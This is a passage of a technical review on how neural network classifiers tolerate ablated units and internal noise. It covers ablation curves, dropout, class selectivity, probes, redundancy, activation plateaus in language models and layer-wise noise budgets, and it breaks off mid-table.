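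They tested the idea on a fully connected network with two hidden layers for MNIST handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network for ImageNet, where an answer counted as correct if the true class was among the network's top five. For each type of network, they shuffled the labels of various fractions of the training images. They then drew ablation curves over ten random orders, using accuracy on the training images, where every network started near 100%. All the curves therefore began at about the same height and ended at chance, so they could differ only in between.

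On all three datasets, the networks with shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than those with true labels, but a network with more shuffled labels did not always have the lower curve. The curves can thus separate heavy memorisation from none, but they are a poor measure of how much a network has memorised. For the two convolutional networks, the curves also leave out the early layers. Removing a unit from those layers did more harm in the same study's single-unit tests, so a budget for the whole network might well be smaller.

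Silencing a unit removes one coordinate of the activation vector, but a network might depend on combinations of units. Morcos and colleagues therefore also added random Gaussian noise to all units at once in the digit and CIFAR-10 networks. They scaled the noise to each unit's variance over the training set. At half strength, a unit whose activation has a standard deviation of 2 receives noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a unit with a standard deviation of 0.1 receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Without this scaling, the same noise could swamp the second unit and barely affect the first. The networks with shuffled labels again failed earlier, so their fragility is not limited to damage that affects one unit at a time.

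### Networks with the same training data

Shuffled labels are an extreme case, so Morcos and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds among ordinary networks. They trained 200 networks of one design on the unaltered CIFAR-10 images, varying only the random starting weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The five networks that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. Across all 200, networks with a larger area under the ablation curve tended to have a smaller generalisation error.

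The 200 networks fell into distinct clusters, however, so any property that differs between clusters could produce such a correlation. The learning rate is an obvious candidate, because Morcos and colleagues varied it to get networks of different quality. But they saw the same relationship within clusters, which is some evidence that the area tracks more than cluster membership.

They also tested whether the area could be used to choose training settings. They trained 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of images per training step). The rank correlation between area and test accuracy was 0.914. In random draws of 48 settings, the setting with the largest area was the most accurate only 13% of the time, but it was among the top five 83% of the time and the top ten 98% of the time. On average, it was about one percentage point less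 accurate than the best setting. In a separate run, the area began to fall when the training and test losses began to diverge, which suggests that it could also be used to decide when to stop training.

Some of the 0.914 correlation may reflect differences in accuracy before ablation. The area under the curve depends on how high the curve starts as well as on how it falls. If two networks lose the same proportion of their accuracy at every level of damage, but one starts at 100% training accuracy and the other at 70%, the second has an area 30% smaller even though they are equally tolerant. A poor learning rate can leave a network with low accuracy on both training and test images. Unless the curves are rescaled to a common starting height, a sweep over learning rates will therefore show a correlation between area and test accuracy even if every network is equally tolerant.

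If the relationship held generally, an engineer could estimate generalisation without setting aside labelled images for testing. Morcos and colleagues proposed this use, but said it needed further work on more complicated datasets. The networks being compared also have to be similar, because some training methods change the budget directly.

### A budget bought with dropout

Morcos and colleagues suspected that dropout protects a network from ablation only up to the fraction of units dropped in training. To test this, they trained networks to classify digits with dropout fractions of 10%, 20% and 30%, using either true or completely shuffled labels. All the networks lost very little training accuracy until the share of ablated units reached the dropout fraction. Beyond that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on true labels, which held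 up about equally well whichever dropout fraction they had trained with.

A network trained with dropout to memorise random labels could therefore lose nearly a third of its units with almost no effect. Its budget would be about 30% if the threshold were a loss of five points, even though it had learned nothing that applies to new images. Dropout produced this tolerance by removing units at random during training, much as ablation did afterwards. It also made memorising harder, since these networks took longer to train and ended with worse solutions at higher dropout fractions, but they still memorised the labels.

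A strict threshold is especially vulnerable to this problem because the curve crosses it early, at ablation fractions that dropout trains the network to tolerate. The halfway budget or the shape of the curve beyond the dropout fraction would have distinguished the two kinds of network. Anyone comparing budgets across networks needs to know how much dropout each was trained with, and in which layers.

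Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard mean and variance within every batch of images, also increased tolerance to ablation. CIFAR-10 networks trained with it had consistently higher ablation curves than networks trained without it. These networks hadn't been trained with units missing, so Morcos and colleagues looked for an explanation in what the units respond to.

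### Selective units

Some units respond strongly to one class and weakly to everything else. Class selectivity measures this tendency. If $\mu_{\max}$ is a unit's average activation for its preferred class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average over all the other classes, then

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

A unit with an average activation of 3.0 for waterfalls and 0.5 for other scenes has a selectivity of (3.0 − 0.5)/(3.0 + 0.5), or about 0.71. For rectified units, whose activations are never negative, selectivity ranges from 0 (the same average activation for every class) to 1 (active for one class only).

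Morcos and colleagues found little evidence that highly selective units matter more than others, although such units look important and much work on explaining networks has concentrated on them. They silenced units one at a time and recorded how much the test loss rose. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than the rest.

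Consistent with this, batch normalisation made units less selective while increasing the mutual information between their activations and the class. Mutual information measures what a unit conveys about all classes, not just the class that activates it most. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selective units may even be harmful, and that explaining a network through them could mislead.

That conclusion rests on the total loss over all classes. A unit that serves a single class can hardly move such a total.

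### Which classes lose accuracy?

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) repeated the single-unit tests and reported the results for each class separately. Its main example was AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Silencing one unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Silencing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. If no other class had changed, overall accuracy would have fallen by 50/365, or 0.14 points.

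Removing a single unit from the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class for more than half of the units, but never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. Chance inflates the largest of 365 changes, especially with only 200 test images per class. But chance should produce large gains as often as large losses, and the most improved class gained only slightly. The affected classes also made sense, as removing the waterfall unit lowered accuracy on fountains and hot springs too.

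As a control, Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to the layer's activation vector, set one coordinate to zero, and rotated the vector back. This also removes one dimension, but the dimension is a mixture of all the units. Removing a mixture did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing a single unit, so the network's information about classes partly lines up with individual units.

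Both results about selectivity can then be true. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing selective units did less harm to overall accuracy, but found that it did more harm to the worst-hit class. A simple classifier trained on the selectivity profiles of units from three networks correctly predicted which of 365 classes would be hurt most by a unit's removal for 38% of the units in two other networks.

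Damage to a single class also accumulates quickly. Zhou and colleagues ran a greedy search for each class to find the units whose removal lowered its accuracy most. Removing five of these units lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, whereas removing equal numbers of random units had almost no effect. A network can therefore have a large ablation budget for overall accuracy but a very small one for a single class, such as bedrooms.

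This pattern changed when Zhou and colleagues trained the network with dropout, silencing half the units of the last convolutional layer at random. Removing any single unit from that layer then did less damage to the worst-hit class, but removing single units from the layer before did more. Some of the specialisation had moved to a layer without dropout. Overall accuracy was two percentage points lower.

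Pruning provides evidence about larger amounts of damage. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *Selective Brain Damage*, trained 30 ImageNet networks at each of several pruning levels and compared them with 30 intact ones. They removed the smallest weights gradually during training, which let the remaining weights adapt, so their results aren't strictly an ablation curve. They counted a class as affected if its accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the overall accuracy did.

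| Weights removed | Change in overall accuracy (points) | Classes affected, of 1,000 | Largest fall in one class (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | −0.02 | 51 | −2.7 (chameleon) |
| 30% | −0.2 | 69 | −4.7 (cleaver) |
| 50% | −0.8 | 145 | −5.5 (frying pan) |
| 70% | −1.7 | 317 | −8.6 (tow truck) |
| 90% | −4.1 | 582 | −16.9 (muzzle) |

The significance test had a 5% false-alarm rate, so it would flag about 50 of the 1,000 classes by chance. The 51 classes flagged at the lightest pruning are therefore no evidence of uneven harm, but the 582 flagged at the heaviest pruning clearly are. Of these 582, 337 did better than the overall change would suggest and 245 did worse. Accuracy rose on some classes, including by 4.7 points on CD players.

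If even a network that can adapt during training loses four times as much on its worst class as on average, an overall budget is a poor guide for a user who cares about particular classes. The experimenter already has the predictions for every image at every damage level, and can draw a separate curve for each class from the same runs.

### Information that is present, used or dispensable

An ablation budget, even a large one, is an unreliable guide to how redundantly a network stores its information. In an invented example, a layer has 100 identical units, each of which outputs 1 for a cat and 0 for anything else. The next layer adds up the outputs, divides by 100, and answers "cat" if the result is at least 0.6. The network can lose any 40 units without a single error, but if it loses one more, it misses every cat. Its budget is therefore 40%, even though the layer started with 100 copies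 of the information and each of the 59 surviving units still identifies cats perfectly.

A layer with no duplicate units could have much the same curve. If each of the 100 units detects a different detail of a cat, and a typical cat photograph activates nearly all of them, silencing units at random lowers the total in about the same way. The 40% budget comes from the margin between the usual total and the threshold of 0.6. We can't tell from the curve alone whether the units duplicate one another or each add something new.

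Three claims about a group of units are easy to run together here:

- **The information is present.** A new classifier, trained on these units' activations alone, can recover the class. Such a classifier is called a probe, and it is usually linear.
- **The network uses it.** Changing these units' activations changes the scores that the existing network computes.
- **The network can do without it.** Accuracy stays up when the units are silent.

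In the layer of identical cat units, all three are true of any single unit. Silencing one lowers the total by 0.01, which shows that the network uses it, but no prediction changes. An experimenter who measures only accuracy would miss this, so it helps to record margins as well.

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared where class information is present in four ImageNet classifiers with where the networks use it. For each class, they sorted the units of each layer into 16 equal groups by their selectivity for that class and their overall activity. They trained a probe on each group, then silenced the group and measured how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of the 1,000 classes.

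The probes did best on groups of units that responded either more to the class than to others or much less to it. Silencing the units that responded much less had no effect on the network's ability to recognise the class, so the network apparently did not use the information that the probes found there. The most damaging group to silence was usually the one that was both highly selective for the class and highly active. In AlexNet, silencing this group in one layer lowered the rank of the correct class by almost 300 places for bookcases, but by no more than 60 in any layer for juncos, a kind of bird. The pattern was weaker in two of the four networks, where other groups also mattered.

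Hayne and colleagues silenced units at zero, which may exaggerate the importance of very active units, since their usual output is furthest from zero.

### Random subsets of a layer

Probes can also measure redundancy directly. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, took networks trained on ImageNet, kept a random subset of the neurons in the last layer before the output, and trained a new linear probe on them for a different task. If $n$ is the number of neurons in the layer, and $f^\star$ is the smallest subset size at which the probes reach on average a share $\delta$ of the accuracy of a probe on the whole layer, then their measure is

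$$\mathrm{DR}(\delta)=1-\frac{f^\star}{n}$$

The ablation budget is the fraction of the layer that can be removed at random with a retrained probe still reaching the target. The values are approximate because they come from only a few subset sizes, with five random subsets of each.

With $\delta$ at 90%, a standard 50-layer network could lose 90% of the 2,048 neurons in this layer when classifying CIFAR-10 images or 37 breeds of pet, 50% when classifying a 100-class version of CIFAR, and only 20% when classifying 102 kinds of flower. The neurons and their activations for a given image were the same for every task, so it makes little sense to call a layer "90% redundant" without naming the task. Different random subsets of the same size performed almost equally well, which means that the useful information was not concentrated in a few neurons.

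To find out what the subsets have in common, Nanda and colleagues also compared them with the layer's top principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. Once a random subset held more than about 20% of the neurons, a probe on it did about as well as a probe on the same number of top principal components. A random subset above that size thus captures most of the variation that any set of the same size could. This can happen when neurons overlap heavily, even if no two are copies.

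This kind of redundancy requires a large enough layer. In a network retrained with only eight neurons in the layer, a probe needed around 90% of them to come close to full accuracy. Dropout made almost no difference at strengths from 0.1 to 0.8, whereas in the digit networks of Morcos and colleagues it protected memorised labels against ablation up to the dropout fraction. The networks and tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, but dropout may mainly change how later layers read the units. That would explain both results, because a new probe learns its own way of reading them.

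That freedom is why a probe result cannot replace an ablation budget. A network that loses 90% of a layer keeps its old output weights, which were trained with all the neurons present. A new probe on the remaining 10% has weights fitted to those neurons. In the layer of identical cat units, a probe would succeed with one unit, while the network fails with 59. The average also hides the same unevenness as before, since accuracy dropped mainly in a few classes when Nanda and colleagues removed neurons.

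### Why wide networks tolerate the loss of half their neurons

Multiplying the surviving outputs by a constant to make up for the ablated ones is a much smaller repair than using a new probe. In the layer of cat units, dividing the sum by the number of survivors instead of by 100 would keep the network correct even with only one unit left. *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Shevchenko and Mondelli, 2020) proves that this repair is enough for certain wide networks. The paper calls this property dropout stability, although it doesn't require dropout in training.

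Their simplest network has one hidden layer of $N$ neurons and averages their contributions. Neuron $i$ has incoming weights $w_i$ and an output weight $a_i$, and $\sigma$ is the activation function. After removing all but a set $\mathcal{A}$ of $M$ neurons and rescaling, the network averages over the survivors:

$$\hat{y}_N(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\,\sigma(x,w_i)\quad\longrightarrow\quad \hat{y}_M(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{A}}a_i\,\sigma(x,w_i)$$

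Shevchenko and Mondelli showed that, if the training steps are small enough, the loss changes by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log M/M}$, where $M$ is the number of surviving neurons. The bound does not depend on the original number $N$. In a very wide network, the trained neurons behave almost like independent draws from one large population, and the output is an average over the draws. A sample of $M$ neurons is therefore about as accurate whether it comes from 2,000 neurons or 200,000, just as a poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one.

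This is distributed coding, since no particular neuron is essential and none has to be a copy of another. It also makes budgets expressed as fractions depend on layer width. If 1,000 neurons are enough for the target accuracy, a layer of 2,000 can lose half and a layer of 10,000 can lose 90%. The second network's budget is much larger, even though both layers are samples from the same population. Comparisons of budgets between networks of different widths should therefore also report how many units were left at failure.

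The theorem requires training to use each example only once, and its constant grows very quickly with the length of training. The choice of which neurons to remove must not depend on the trained weights, so the guarantee covers random removal orders but not targeted ones. For networks with more layers, the number of surviving neurons must also be large compared with the input dimension, and the proof assumes that the first and last layers stay fixed during training.

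In experiments that relaxed some of these conditions, Shevchenko and Mondelli trained every layer, then removed half the neurons from each hidden layer and rescaled the rest. With 3,200 neurons per layer, the error of a digit classifier rose from under 2% to about 3%. The error of a CIFAR-10 classifier, which received features from an existing network instead of raw pixels, rose from under 14% to under 16%. With 12,800 neurons, error rose by only 0.35 percentage points for the digit classifier, but by 3.6 points for a CIFAR-10 network with four layers.

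Plain ablation omits the rescaling, which matters more in some networks than in others. With one hidden layer and no constant added to the class scores, halving all the scores doesn't change which is highest, so accuracy stays the same. Where fixed biases or thresholds come after the silenced layer, as in the cat example, the unscaled network can fail even though the information and most of the mechanism are intact.

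### Budgets that depend on direction

Zhou and colleagues used random rotations to test whether units are special directions in a classifier. More recently, researchers have studied a similar question about arbitrary directions in language models by measuring how far an activation can move before the output responds.

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim perturbed the vector that the layers of a small language model read from and add to, rotating it towards a random direction while keeping its length constant. When he started from a vector produced by real text, the model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. This flat region is called an activation plateau, and it was absent when he started from a random vector. The angle at which the plateau ends is a failure budget for one direction.

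The interest in plateaus comes from the theory of superposition, which holds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. The feature directions then can't all be at right angles, so each active feature interferes slightly with the others. If a network also computes with features packed in this way, it should need error correction that suppresses the interference but lets genuine features through. A plateau by itself is weak evidence for superposition. One commenter on Heimersheim's report argued that a model that behaves correctly and represents concepts as directions would give the same results without it. Heimersheim later lost some confidence in his second finding, that directions towards other real activations are especially sensitive, because of problems with the baseline.

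Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, devised a sharper test. They compared the budget along a candidate feature direction with the budget along mixtures of two such directions. To get a candidate for gender, for example, they averaged the difference in activations between sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home". Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the angles at which the response crosses a threshold along each direction alone, and $\alpha(\varphi)$ the angle for a mixture, where $\varphi$ runs from 0 (only the first direction) to 90 degrees (only the second). They fitted the exponent $p$ in

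$$\sin\alpha(\varphi)=\Big(\frac{\cos^p\varphi}{\sin^p\alpha_1}+\frac{\sin^p\varphi}{\sin^p\alpha_2}\Big)^{-1/p}$$

If $p$ is 2, the model tolerates mixtures as well as pure directions, after adjusting for each direction's sensitivity. If $p$ is above 2, it tolerates mixtures better, as error correction would require. A network with $p=2$ could not have more favoured directions than dimensions, so superposition requires $p$ above 2.

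Across pairs of candidate directions in the language model Gemma-2-9B, the mean exponent was 2.42 and the median 2.30. Random directions averaged 2.03, and a stricter control, built from differences between unrelated sentences, averaged 2.05. The result for candidate directions also held in five other language models, and the exponent fell towards 2 as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the candidates towards random directions.

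The difference is consistent but small. For two equally sensitive directions, the formula implies that an even mixture breaks the plateau when the sine of the angle is $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times its value for a pure direction. With $p=2.3$, that factor is about 1.05, so the model tolerates roughly 5% more of the mixture. The factor would be 1.41 if each direction had a completely independent threshold.

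Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true exponent may be higher, because their candidates are only approximately aligned with the model's real features. In an artificial network with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for the exact feature directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for moderately misaligned ones. This makes their explanation plausible but doesn't verify it for language models, whose true features are unknown. They also acknowledge that plateaus might reflect general robustness learned in training, or a tendency to pull unusual activations back towards familiar ones, rather than correction of individual features.

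The exponent does not work as a feature detector either. In preliminary experiments, some of the directions with the highest exponents did not otherwise behave like features. An exponent above 2 seems to be necessary for a feature direction but not sufficient.

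## How much noise inside the network breaks a classifier?

Unlike a silenced unit, a noisy unit still carries information about the image, but with a random error added. If every run draws fresh noise, averaging $N$ runs shrinks that error by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, whereas rerunning a network with silenced units gives the same answer as before. Noise also has no maximum strength, so its axis needs a unit of measurement, and the choice of unit causes most of the difficulty in comparing noise budgets.

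### Noise on activations and on weights

Let $x$ be a unit's activation without noise, $\xi$ a random number with mean zero and standard deviation one, and $\sigma$ the strength of the noise. The noisy activation $y$ is then

$$y=x+\sigma\xi\ \ \text{(additive)},\qquad y=x\,(1+\sigma\xi)\ \ \text{(multiplicative)}$$

When $\sigma = 0.5$, additive noise causes a typical error of 0.5 whether the activation is 0 or 4. Multiplicative noise causes a typical error of 2 when the activation is 4 and no error when it is 0.

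It also matters whether the units in a layer share their noise. Kolesnikov and Semenova (2025), in *Impact of internal noise on convolutional neural networks*, distinguish uncorrelated noise, where every unit draws its own $\xi$, from correlated noise, where the whole layer gets the same one. If an output adds up the layer's activations with weights $W_j$, additive noise gives it a variance of

$$\sigma^2\sum_j W_j^2\ \ \text{(uncorrelated)},\qquad \sigma^2\Big(\sum_j W_j\Big)^2\ \ \text{(correlated)}$$

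Correlated noise cancels when the positive and negative weights balance, but uncorrelated noise does not. Kolesnikov and Semenova compared two digit classifiers of the same design, with 3,380 units before the output and test accuracies of 92.3% and 92.1%. By these formulas, uncorrelated noise affects both networks almost equally, with average variances that differ by less than 7%. Correlated noise gives the first network over three times the variance of the second on average, and about 550 times as much at the output for the digit 1. Two almost equally accurate networks can therefore differ greatly in how much noise reaches their outputs. The study measured only output variance, so it is unclear whether their accuracy under noise would also differ.

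Noise on the weights replaces each weight $w_i$ with $w_i+\sigma\xi_i$. A neuron's weighted sum then becomes

$$\sum_i (w_i+\sigma\xi_i)\,x_i=\sum_i w_i x_i+\sigma\sum_i \xi_i x_i$$

and the last term has a standard deviation of $\sigma\|x\|$, where $\|x\|$ is the length of the input vector. For a single image, weight noise thus acts like additive noise on the weighted sum. But if the errors come from writing the weights imprecisely into an analog memory, they stay the same for every image, and repeating the run doesn't average them out.

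### A strength needs a scale

We can't interpret an additive noise strength of 0.5 without knowing how large the activations are. A rectified unit passes on positive sums unchanged and outputs zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights and bias by ten multiplies its activation by ten. If we then divide its outgoing weights by ten, the class scores don't change for any image, but additive noise on the activation reaches the next layer at a tenth of its former size. Doing this for a whole layer raises its budget for additive noise tenfold. The budget for multiplicative noise doesn't change, because that noise grows in proportion to the activation.

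This loophole also appears in practice. Borras and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, LeNet-5, with additive noise, once with free weights and once with weights held between −1 and 1. With batch normalisation, the free weights were on average 13 to 51 times as large as the restricted ones, depending on the layer, and the network with free weights was more robust. Without batch normalisation, the two networks had weights of about the same size and were about equally robust.

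Studies set the noise scale in different ways. Morcos and colleagues measured noise relative to each unit's own variation, and others measure it relative to the length of the whole activation vector. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) holds the average variance per dimension constant, so that within one layer, noise spread evenly over all units can be compared fairly with noise that follows the network's own patterns of variation. This doesn't make noise levels comparable between layers with different activations.

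Weight noise also has to be measured relative to the size of the weights. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025), accuracy fell to near-random levels when the noise was well above the average standard deviation of the weights. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) scale the noise to the largest weight in each filter. An analog memory has a limited range, so if the weights grow, the same range has to represent larger numbers and the noise grows in proportion. Enlarging the weights therefore doesn't make the network more robust.

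### Walking Noise, one layer at a time

Adding the same noise to every layer shows how much the network as a whole can take, but not where it breaks. The method that Borras and colleagues call Walking Noise puts the noise in a single layer and moves it along:

1. Choose a layer and a type of noise, and leave all other layers free of noise.
2. Measure accuracy at a range of strengths $\sigma$, repeating with several training seeds.
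3. Fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results, giving less weight to points that vary a lot between repetitions.
4. Read off the midpoint noise level $\mu$, then move the noise to the next layer and start again.

The fitted curve is a logistic function,

$$F(\sigma)=\frac{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}{1+e^{(\sigma-\mu)/s}}+a_{\min}$$

where $a_{\max}$ is the accuracy without noise, $a_{\min}$ is normally the chance level, and $s$ sets how gradual the fall is. At $\sigma=\mu$ the denominator is 2, so the accuracy is halfway between the two. Compared with looking for the first measurement below a threshold, the fit uses all the points and comes with an error estimate. It also assumes that accuracy falls once, in one smooth drop. For multiplicative noise in a LeNet-5 without batch normalisation, accuracy fell to a plateau, stayed there, and then fell again, and Borras and colleagues needed two stacked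 logistic curves to describe it.

The layers nearest the input and the output generally tolerated the least additive noise. In LeNet-5 networks trained with noise and batch normalisation, the convolutional and fully connected layers tolerated much more noise than the layers without weights. Without batch normalisation, the pattern was less regular, and the last two layers tolerated an unusually large amount of noise. Borras and colleagues point out that these two layers have few outputs, so less total noise enters there.

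The layer-by-layer levels are also useful for protecting a network. Borras and colleagues added noise to every layer of networks trained without it, then ran each layer several times to average some of the noise away. They first ran every layer twice, then kept the total number of runs the same but gave more of them to the layers with low midpoint levels. The uneven split was better in all six networks tested. It raised the accuracy of a fully connected digit classifier from 68.2% to 87.1%, but that of a LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10 only from 57.2% to 62.4%.

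### Training with the noise

A midpoint noise level can describe two quite different experiments. In one, a finished network runs under noise for the first time at the test. In the other, noise of the same strength is present throughout training. These are the levels that Borras and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 with noise in all layers:

| Network | Batch normalisation | Additive, test only | Additive, training and test | Multiplicative, test only | Multiplicative, training and test |
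| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | no | 1.63 | 2.89 | 0.37 | 0.655 |
| Fully connected | yes | 0.33 | 2.11 | 0.30 | 0.642 |
| LeNet-5 | no | 0.25 | 1.62 | 0.28 | 0.625 |
| LeNet-5 | yes | 0.20 | 1.95 | 0.22 | 0.629 |

Training with noise raised every level, in one case almost tenfold, but the curves behind the two kinds of column measure different things. In the "test only" experiments, one trained network is tested with more and more noise, which gives a failure budget in the sense used so far. In the others, Borras and colleagues trained a new network at every noise strength. The midpoint is then the noise at which this design can no longer learn the task well, so it isn't the failure budget of any single network.

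*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, the doctoral thesis of *Walking Noise* co-author Bernhard Klein, shows that training with noise can change how networks rank in their tolerance of it. With noise only at test time, the midpoint levels on CIFAR-10 were 0.29 for LeNet-5, 0.15 for the 11-layer VGG-11 and 0.49 for ResNet-18. With noise in training as well, they were 2.59, 2.96 and 3.02. VGG-11 was the most fragile of the three in the first experiment but tolerated more noise than LeNet-5 in the second. The thesis attributes ResNet-18's robustness to its skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged.

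The effect of batch normalisation also seems to differ between the two experiments. Borras and colleagues tested ten pairs of networks, over five datasets, that had trained without noise. In every pair, the network with batch normalisation had the lower midpoint level for both additive and multiplicative noise. The networks without batch normalisation may have larger activations, which might explain the additive result but can't explain the multiplicative one. When the networks trained with additive noise, batch normalisation raised the midpoint level for LeNet-5 on all four image datasets and lowered it for the fully connected network on all five datasets.

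The thesis and the paper give different explanations. The thesis argues that batch normalisation cancels any growth in the weights and so removes a network's main defence against additive noise. The paper finds the largest growth, and the layers most robust to noise, in networks with batch normalisation. Part of the disagreement may come from where the noise enters. Larger weights help if it enters directly after a convolution, because they make the signal larger relative to the noise, but not if it enters after the normalisation step, which has already undone the growth.

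Measuring a failure budget for a network trained with noise requires fixing the training noise and varying the test noise. In *Internal noise in hardware deep and recurrent neural networks helps with learning*, Kolesnikov and Semenova (2025) trained a digit classifier with 20 hidden units at noise strengths $\sigma$ of 0, 0.14, 0.45 and 1, then tested each version over a range of strengths. (The papers from this group report an intensity $D$, where $\sigma=\sqrt{2D}$.) For uncorrelated noise, the version trained at 0.45 was about as accurate as the one trained without noise when the test had no noise, at close to 90%, and more accurate when the test had a lot. With additive noise at a training strength of 1, accuracy was about 35% in training and recovered only to about 60% when they reduced the test noise.

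Correlated additive noise hardly affected the networks trained with it, even at strengths above those used in training. The variance formula suggests why. If the weights into each output sum to the same number, shared noise shifts all ten scores equally, so the highest stays the highest. A network can learn such weights without making its activations any larger.

Klein's thesis trained larger networks on CIFAR-10, each at one fixed noise strength. Each network did best when the test noise matched the training noise, and its advantage shrank quickly when the two differed. Drawing a new noise strength for each training image made the networks robust over a broader range. Too wide a spread of strengths reduced accuracy, and a spread of about 0.4 times the average strength was a good compromise.

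### Noise that a network can ignore

For multiplicative noise, some layers have no midpoint. Borras and colleagues trained networks with batch normalisation and with multiplicative noise at a single layer, raising $\sigma$ to $10^{10}$. For some layers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 never fell by more than 10 percentage points.

The activations had split into two groups, one near zero and one of enormous values. Multiplying by a random number leaves a zero at zero and almost always leaves an enormous value large, whether positive or negative. So the difference between "off" and "on" still reaches the later layers, even though the exact values are lost. To test this, Borras and colleagues replaced all the values in each group with a single number. Accuracy barely changed, so the network was using little more than which group each value was in.

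Noise in the last few layers still reduced accuracy to chance. Borras and colleagues think the network needs a normalisation step after the noise to turn the huge values back into usable ones. This would also explain why the levels in the table for noise in all layers stay below 1.

The defence can still work when additive noise follows multiplicative noise. In that order, a convolutional layer of LeNet-5 withstood additive noise up to about ten times as strong. When the order was reversed and both types were strong, accuracy fell to chance because the additive noise had already replaced the zeros with other values.

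### How noise shrinks on its way through the network

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, measured how noise spreads through VGG-19, a 19-layer network with 92.45% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. They added Gaussian noise, scaled to 10% of the input's length, to the input of one layer and compared the noisy and clean vectors in every later layer. The relative error, $\|\hat{x}^i-x^i\|/\|x^i\|$, fell rapidly from layer to layer. Here $x^i$ is the clean vector at layer $i$ and $\hat{x}^i$ is the noisy one.

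A single layer without its activation function is enough to show how this can happen. Suppose the layer multiplies a vector $x$ with $h$ entries by a matrix $M$. Random noise that enters with relative length $r$ leaves with a relative length of about

$$r\cdot\frac{\|M\|_F\,\|x\|}{\sqrt{h}\,\|Mx\|}$$

where $\|M\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $M$. The noise shrinks if the layer stretches the signal more than it stretches a typical random direction.

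For example, a layer with 100 directions might stretch one of them tenfold and leave the other 99 unchanged. A signal of length 1 along the stretched direction comes out with length 10. Random noise of length 0.1 spreads over all 100 directions, so little of it is stretched, and it comes out with length about 0.14. The layer therefore reduces the relative error from 10% to about 1.4%.

Arora and colleagues found that the layers of VGG-19 favoured the signal in this way far more after training than before, especially from the eighth layer up. The effect was also larger in an AlexNet trained on true CIFAR-10 labels than in one trained on shuffled labels, which agrees with the noise test by Morcos and colleagues.

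None of this protects a network against an attacker who chooses the direction of the noise. In the example, putting the whole 0.1 along the stretched direction produces an output error of length 1, which is still 10% of the signal. If the signal lay partly in other directions and the layer stretched it only fivefold, the error would grow to 20% of the signal. How much a layer stretches random noise depends on its average over all directions, but it can stretch chosen noise by as much as its maximum. This difference can recur at every layer of a deep network.

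Earlier bounds on generalisation multiply together the largest possible amplification of each layer, as the bound for crashed neurons does. Arora and colleagues got a bound orders of magnitude smaller by treating the error as random.

A network that attenuates noise can still have a small failure budget, because an image with a tiny margin can change class even after the noise has shrunk to 1%. The experiment measured the length of the error at one noise level, not the number of wrong answers.

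### Depth, width and the place where noise enters

In *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026) added noise to the outputs of one hidden layer at a time in small digit classifiers, and found that the first hidden layer was always the most sensitive. If noise shrank as it passed through the layers, it should instead do less harm the earlier it entered. The networks had one, two or three hidden layers of 20 units each and were trained without noise. Their units apply the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, whose output lies between 0 and 1. Without added noise, test accuracy was 94.2% with one hidden layer, 94.3% with two and 93.8% with three.

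They attribute this to the weights. A weight matrix multiplies the variance of independent noise by the number of incoming units times the mean squared weight. In the deepest network, this factor was 13.3 between the first and second hidden layers and 17.0 between the second and third, so the noise seems to grow at each step.

That calculation leaves out the sigmoid, which has a slope of at most 1/4 and so divides the variance by at least 16. Noise from the first hidden layer therefore reaches the outputs of the second with at most 0.83 times its original variance, which is less than noise added there directly would have. It still does more harm, so its total variance can't be the reason. One possibility is that the noise is no longer independent across units, because every unit in the second layer receives a mixture of the same 20 random numbers. The later weights may amplify this shared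 noise more than independent noise.

The conflict with the VGG-19 result is also less direct than it looks. Arora and colleagues scaled the noise to each layer's activations and measured relative length, whereas Maksimov and colleagues used the same absolute noise strength in every layer and measured accuracy. The networks also differ enormously in size. Neither study shows whether early or late noise is worse for classifiers in general.

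Width has a clearer effect. Maksimov and colleagues trained further networks with three hidden layers:

| Units in the hidden layers | Test accuracy without noise |
| --- | --- |
| 10, 10, 10 | 87.6% |
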